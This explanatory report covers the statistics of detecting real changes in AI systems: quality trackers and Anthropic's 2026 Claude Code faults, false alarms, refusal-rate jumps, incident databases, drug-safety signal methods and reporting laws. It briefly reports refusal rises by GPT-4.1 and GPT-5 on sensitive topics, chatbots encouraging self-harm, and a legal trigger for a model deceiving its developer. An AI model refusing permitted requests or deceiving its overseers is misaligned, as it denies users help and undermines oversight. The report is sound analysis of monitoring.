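The fault probably explains only part of the fall, although it seems to vindicate the alert. A 4-point fall over 655 runs means about 26 fewer successes. The fault could have affected at most three days' tests, or 150 runs, so it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by more than 17 points to account for the whole fall. One forum user mentioned a pass rate of 50%, which is 8 points below the baseline. A fall of that size on all three days would lower the monthly rate by only 1.8 points. More than half of the measured fall may therefore have come from noise, an inaccurate baseline or something else.

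### Faults that the tests missed

Chauvin and colleagues note that the faults Anthropic admitted to in September 2025 had gone undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fault that affects a minority of requests is hard to see in an average. If it lowers the pass rate by 10 percentage points on 16% of requests, the overall rate falls by only 1.6 points. An unpaired test would need about 15,000 runs from before the fault and 15,000 from after it to detect that drop 80% of the time. At 50 runs a day, collecting the second set would take ten months.

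In the spring of 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic at first pointed out that it had listed some changes in its public changelog, according to Fortune (2026). In late April it published a much fuller account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes three separate causes:

| What Anthropic changed | When | Why its tests didn't stop it |
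|---|---|---|
| It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed only slightly lower intelligence on most tasks, with much shorter waits |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | The bug affected only sessions that a user had left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it |
| It told the model to keep its messages short | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of testing found no decline on the chosen evaluations |

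Users reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found these reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the causes.

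More runs of the same tests wouldn't have exposed the deletion bug, because a benchmark usually starts a new session for each task and so never leaves one idle for an hour. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reports having 11 idle sessions open at the time and estimates spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. The bug was therefore common in at least one developer's work, even though tests rarely triggered it. A monitor that queried the API would have missed all three problems, because they affected only Anthropic's own products.

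Some users had better evidence than an impression. The blog Rentier Digital reports that Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 234,760 actions taken by Claude Code and found that the number of files it read before each edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2.0. Laurenzo may have chosen this measure because the agent already seemed careless, and the tasks may have changed. But a fall this large across so many actions is very unlikely to be random noise.

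Anthropic found the third fault only when it removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company immediately withdrew the instruction to be brief. If the drop was 3 percentage points from a pass rate near 58%, detecting it reliably without pairing would take about 4,200 runs per version.

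Anthropic also found that 3% drop by trying several instructions on several evaluations, and it reported the combination that showed a change without saying how many it had tried. The drop appeared in two models, which makes it more credible, but the winner's curse may have exaggerated it. Removing the instruction was still sensible, since doing so had almost no downside and leaving a harmful instruction in place would have affected every user.

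### A false alarm in the same spring

One of that spring's alarms was clearly wrong. A post about the BridgeBench benchmark claimed to prove that Anthropic had weakened Claude Opus 4.6, because its accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. BeInCrypto reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft found that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both tests, accuracy had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of the 15-point fall therefore came from the added tasks, and comparing only the shared tasks would have avoided the mistake.

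Anthropic's later admission is only weak evidence that this alarm was right. At least one of the three confirmed faults was active on 43 of the 48 days from March 4 to April 20, so an alarm raised at random during that period would have had about a 90% chance of coinciding with a real fault. When a company changes its product this often, a matching date is not enough to show that a tracker detected a fault. The fault also has to be large enough to explain the shift, and it has to affect the version of the product that the tracker measured.

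### Jumps in refusals

AI Watchman recorded two rises in refusals in 2025, one by GPT-4.1 on Israel in August and one by GPT-5 on medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues note that the first came during the war in Gaza and the second as Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion drugs. They present these findings as a starting point for researchers and journalists.

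The timing adds little evidence that the changes were real, because for most of the monitor's 52 categories, a news search would turn up some relevant event in any two-week period.

Each category also has few pages, about 60 on average, and overall refusal rates ranged from only 1.2% to 3.9%. If every page had a 2% chance of being refused, a category of that size would average about one refusal per wave. The chance of five or more refusals, a rate of at least 8%, would be less than 1%. But the chart has 260 lines, so about two would reach that level by chance in each wave.

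This probably overstates the noise, because models tend to refuse a few pages nearly every time and most pages never. AI Watchman asks about each page only once per wave, so it takes several waves to show which pages a model consistently refuses. If a model refuses the same five pages about abortion for three waves, chance is a very poor explanation. If it refuses five different pages in the second wave and none in the third, the jump was probably noise.

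Dai and colleagues have stronger evidence for a difference between two models. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, so the result doesn't depend on one category out of 52. OpenAI had also said that GPT-5 would refuse less, so the prediction came from outside the data.

### How many of these alarms were false

| Source of the alarms | Changes flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 37 | None confirmed or refuted |
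| B3IT | 8 | One matches a public changelog |
| MarginLab, January 2026 | 1 | A real fault explains part of the fall at most |
| BridgeBench, April 2026 | 1 | False |
| AI Watchman, the two rises above | 2 | Neither settled |

Of these 49 alarms, one is clearly right and one is clearly wrong, so the share of false alarms could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. Strict thresholds make a low share more likely for the first two trackers, but that conclusion is based on the design of their tests, not on what happened afterward.

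Whether an alarm is false depends on what it is supposed to detect. If a new graphics chip slightly alters token probabilities, a tracker of endpoints is correct to flag the change, but reporting it as a change in the model's behavior would be a false alarm. Trackers that raise no alarms get little attention, so public examples overrepresent the ones that do.

Companies could settle many cases by publishing every change they make. Without their help, researchers could still measure the false alarm rate by running a tracker on servers whose model and software they keep fixed. Chauvin and colleagues compared each unmodified model with itself 1,000 times in the laboratory, but they used a different test on commercial endpoints. If they applied the 12-deviation rule to 20 fixed endpoints for six months and saw no alarms, they could say with 95% confidence that the rule produces at most 0.3 false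 alarms per endpoint per year. The rule produced 0.86 alarms per endpoint per year on commercial endpoints, so at most about 35% of those would be false if commercial servers are no noisier than the researchers' own.

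## Spikes in reported AI incidents

The trackers in the previous section question models directly, so their operators can reduce noise by asking more questions. Incident databases instead collect news stories and other public reports of harm involving AI, and nobody can draw a second sample of last month's accidents. The number of records also depends on more than how dangerous the systems are:

expected records = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports × records per reported harm

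Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts combine the first three factors. For most kinds of harm, there is no public data on how many people use the systems involved.

If chatbot use doubles and journalists become 25% more likely to cover a chatbot story, a category that used to get 4 records a month will average 10, even though using a chatbot is no more dangerous than before. Correcting for chance would not remove this rise, because the number of reports really has increased.

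### How the two main databases count

Anyone can submit a news article or court filing to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. A later lawsuit about the same event doesn't count as a new incident. The editors don't rule on whether each allegation is true.

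The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then label each event as an incident (AI led to harm), a hazard (AI plausibly could) or unrelated.

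Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports 148 new AIID incidents from May to July 2026. In mid-November, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards, roughly 2,000 more than two months earlier.

| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts | Editors | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harms and near harms | Harms and plausible future harms |
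| Latest total | Incident numbers up to 1618 (July 2026) | About 19,051 (November 2026) |
| Recent pace | 1.6 a day | 34 a day |

Much of the difference in pace comes from the definitions. The OECD's November entries include United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and a survey in which investors named AI as a financial risk. The AIID leaves out forecasts and general warnings.

The AIID's 148 new incidents were also up from the 109 Atherton reported for the previous three months. For independent events, the variance of a count is about equal to the count, so the z-score of the increase is 39/√257, or 2.4, and the p-value is about 0.015. But at least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed fake videos around an election and searched the local news for earlier cases. Without those 15, the z-score falls to 1.5. Kosovo also accounts for 14 of the 25 incidents in the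 political category. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

New records often describe old events. Of the first 122 incidents in that batch, only about a third are dated between May and July 2026, and one is from 2020. *RiskNet* (2026), which presents a data set of AI incidents from the news, explains that a publication date may be that of an early report, a follow-up or a retrospective, so analysts have to choose which date to use for a trend.

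Duplicate records can also inflate incident counts. The OECD says its software will probably treat an article as a new event if it appears more than four days after the original article. News coverage of a trial could therefore add a second record for an accident that happened a year earlier. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which combined three databases to study harm to children, warns that the databases may record related events separately.

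One record can also represent thousands of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six described individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composites, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about user numbers. The number of records rose sixfold, but the estimated number of harms behind them rose at least five-thousandfold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

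The AIID also keeps updating its counts for earlier years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Atherton and McGregor add that merging two names for the same company can change that company's total without any new incident. The OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024 and began relabeling older events, so a jump around that date could come from the new method. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to sort AIID incidents into categories. Changing those models could shift the counts in many categories at once, just as changing the judge can shift many results in a behavior monitor.

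### Comparing reports with real accidents

Self-driving cars offer a rare check on press-based counts, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 793 of these reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

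The comparison is a little unfair because the AIID includes incidents outside California and never had more than four in a month. Counts that small are too noisy to track anything closely. But noise doesn't explain why the AIID and the collision counts diverged after October 2023, when a robotaxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian and Cruise suspended its service. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID count rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but a reader relying on the AIID would have seen no sign that collisions had fallen.

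Press attention can also distort long-term trends, in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI produces more reports, but that each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine, and that the second effect is probably much stronger. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases based on the news overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A high count for one company may therefore reflect its fame or its number of users.

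Headlines rarely mention these problems. In TIME, Booth (2026) reported that AI incidents had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The figures come from the AIID and don't account for growth in use. Abraham and colleagues describe a clearer case. In a February 2026 roundup of 108 new incidents, Atherton wrote that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) had become a default business model. Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

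According to the OECD monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* similarly compares 14 themes by their share of coverage. Using shares adjusts for the growth of AI news, but a theme's share can fall just because another theme grew. If privacy accounts for 40 of 200 incidents one year and 40 of 400 the next, its share halves even though its count stays the same.

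### How often a category spikes by chance

Even if use, reporting and risk all stay the same, monthly counts vary. The usual model for counting independent events is the *Poisson distribution*. If a category averages μ records a month, the chance of exactly n is

P(n) = μⁿ × e^(−μ) / n!

For a category that averages 4, adding up the chances of 0 to 9 records gives 99.19%. The chance of 10 or more is therefore 0.81% for this category alone. In a database with 60 such categories, the probability that at least one reaches 10 is

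1 − 0.9919^60 = 39%

The database would have about six of these spikes a year, each of them two and a half times the category's average.

Real counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, because one cause can produce several records. A scandal prompts journalists to look for similar cases, or an editor spends a week on one country. Statisticians measure the extra variation by dividing the variance by the mean, which gives 1 for a Poisson distribution. Abraham and colleagues found a ratio of 1.2 for self-driving incidents. For deepfakes, it was 1.85 even after they allowed for trends and press attention. The *negative binomial* distribution, a wider version of the Poisson, can describe such counts:

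| Variance divided by mean | Chance that one category reaches 10 | Chance that any of 60 does | Count needed for a global p-value below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 0.8% | 39% | 13 |
| 1.2 | 1.5% | 61% | 14 |
| 1.85 | 4.1% | 92% | 17 |

Counting articles instead of incidents makes the problem far worse. If every incident produced exactly k articles, the variance-to-mean ratio would be k, because multiplying a count by k multiplies its mean by k and its variance by k². The 75 self-driving incidents had 565 reports, or about 7.5 each. Some incidents get much more coverage than others, which raises the ratio further. Abraham and colleagues also give a ratio of 12 to 14, apparently for counts by report date.

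The most recent months need a separate correction, because many of their incidents haven't reached the database yet. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to appear. Deepfake incidents since 2021 typically took one day, but a few took much longer, so Abraham and colleagues multiplied the latest month's count by up to five. The correction also multiplies noise, so one extra record in the latest month can add up to five incidents to the corrected count.

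### How drug-safety agencies handle reports

Drug regulators have had the same problem for decades. Doctors, patients and companies send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports of suspected side effects, but the FDA can't tell from these reports how many people took each drug. A publicized warning about a side effect also tends to prompt more reports of it.

Analysts partly avoid the problem by comparing drugs with each other. For each pair of a drug and a reaction, they calculate

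expected count = (reports that name the drug × reports that name the reaction) / all reports

A popular drug gets more reports of every kind, which raises its expected counts too. The same calculation works for AI. If a database has 1,000 incidents, with 200 involving a particular chatbot and 20 involving self-harm, the expected number involving both is 200 × 20 / 1,000, or 4. If the actual number is 10, the ratio of actual to expected is 2.5.

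The largest ratios tend to come from pairs with very few reports, so in 1999 the statistician William DuMouchel proposed shrinking the ratios with a *gamma-Poisson* model. The model assumes that each count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of λE, where E is the expected count and λ is the true ratio. The true ratios vary from pair to pair according to a gamma distribution, a curve that allows only positive values. If that curve has a mean of 1 and a shape of a (a larger a means that the true ratios are closer to 1), the best estimate after N reports is

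(a + N) / (a + E)

In effect, the analyst adds the shape parameter, *a*, to both the observed and the expected number of reports. If *a* is 4, ten reports against four expected give a ratio of 14/8, or 1.75, instead of 10/4, or 2.5.

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio | Value the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.1 |
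| 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The first pair has the highest raw ratio but the lowest shrunken ratio. A common rule in drug safety flags a pair only if the value in the last column is at least 2, so it would not flag a pair with ten reports against four expected. DuMouchel's full model combines two gamma curves so that it can describe many ordinary pairs and a few extreme ones. It estimates the curves' shapes from the whole table of drugs and reactions.

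The result depends heavily on the chosen shape. A shape of 4 implies that counts averaging 4 have a variance of twice their mean, which is close to the ratio for deepfakes. For self-driving incidents, the variance is 1.2 times the mean, which implies a shape of 20 and would shrink the same 2.5 to 1.25. The model also treats all the extra variation as differences in the true ratio. If some of it comes from bursts of press coverage, even the shrunken figure overstates the change in risk.

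### How well the signals hold up

In 2013, Harpaz and colleagues tested several of these methods on side effects that researchers had already confirmed or ruled out. The methods distinguished the two groups reasonably well, although some side effects were much easier to detect than others.

In the BMJ, Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) followed 603 potential safety signals that the FDA announced between 2008 and 2019. Most of the signals the FDA had resolved led to regulatory action, often a change to the drug's label. But in a sample of signals from 2014 and 2015, published studies supported only about a third of the resulting actions. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence for the others, so they weren't necessarily mistakes. FDA staff had also reviewed these signals before announcing them, so an unreviewed list from a statistical scan would probably do worse.

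AI incident databases are less suited to the method. The FDA has tens of millions of reports, while the AIID had 1,618 incidents by July 2026. Spread over 50 companies and 60 kinds of harm, those incidents average about half an incident per company-harm pair. Drugs also stay the same from year to year, but Atherton and McGregor warn that an AI product can change substantially while keeping its name.

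Comparing products can also mislead. If a chatbot becomes worse in every way, its total number of reported incidents rises along with the number in each category, so none of its ratios stands out. If journalists cover self-harm mainly when it involves the most famous chatbot, that chatbot will have a high self-harm ratio even if it is no more dangerous than its rivals.

A spike in incident reports can be easier to investigate for AI than for drugs. Researchers can't ethically give patients a drug to see whether it harms them, but a monitor can send a chatbot hundreds of prompts about self-harm in an afternoon. Spikes are therefore a good way to choose what to test. Testing works less well when the harm developed over thousands of messages or when the company has withdrawn the version involved.

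### When one event is enough

A claim that robotaxi accidents are becoming more common needs a correction for the number of categories the analyst searched, because chance can push up a rate in any month. A claim that a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian needs no such correction, because the event either happened or didn't, regardless of how many categories or news stories the analyst searched to find it. Once a severe event is verified, a monitor should report it immediately, without waiting for a second.

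Verifying an incident means checking whether it happened, whether the AI system contributed to it, and how serious the harm was. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold broad descriptions, while developers can collect much more detailed data about their own systems. Outsiders may therefore be able to confirm a death but not what a chatbot wrote beforehand.

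Selective reporting can still mislead people about the cause. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of those deaths will reach the news because the person had used the chatbot. Use alone is very weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to a death, but a transcript in which it encourages the person to die by suicide is strong evidence.

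A single event also can't show how common a problem is. Cruise's accident was a good reason to investigate its cars, but it didn't show whether they crashed more often than human drivers. That comparison would have required knowing the number of miles driven.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, both require companies to report certain incidents:

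| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | The same kinds of serious incident | Theft of or tampering with a model that leads to injury or death, loss of control with the same result, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely |
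| Who receives it | National authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

(SB 53 doesn't count deception that a test was designed to provoke.)

The AI Act's Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, and SB 53 since January 2026. Article 73 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Mengesha and colleagues describe these duties as narrow and note that neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires authorities to publish individual reports. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers only a few developers, takes effect in 2027.

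Every trigger in the table is a single event. A company whose chatbot gave slightly more bad medical advice each month would have nothing to report under either law until someone was seriously harmed. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how their products perform in use. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyze the data, so each company can decide what counts as a trend.

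EU law on medical devices goes further by requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if it could affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. Manufacturers must also specify in advance how they will detect such an increase, including the period they will observe. A similar rule for AI would require companies to count uses as well as incidents, which would provide the denominator that public databases lack.

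SB 53 comes closest to addressing trends by requiring an annual summary of anonymized reports, starting in 2027. Only very severe incidents have to be reported, so the counts should be tiny. A rise from one incident in one summary to four in the next could be chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, at least four of the five incidents would fall in the second year about 19% of the time.
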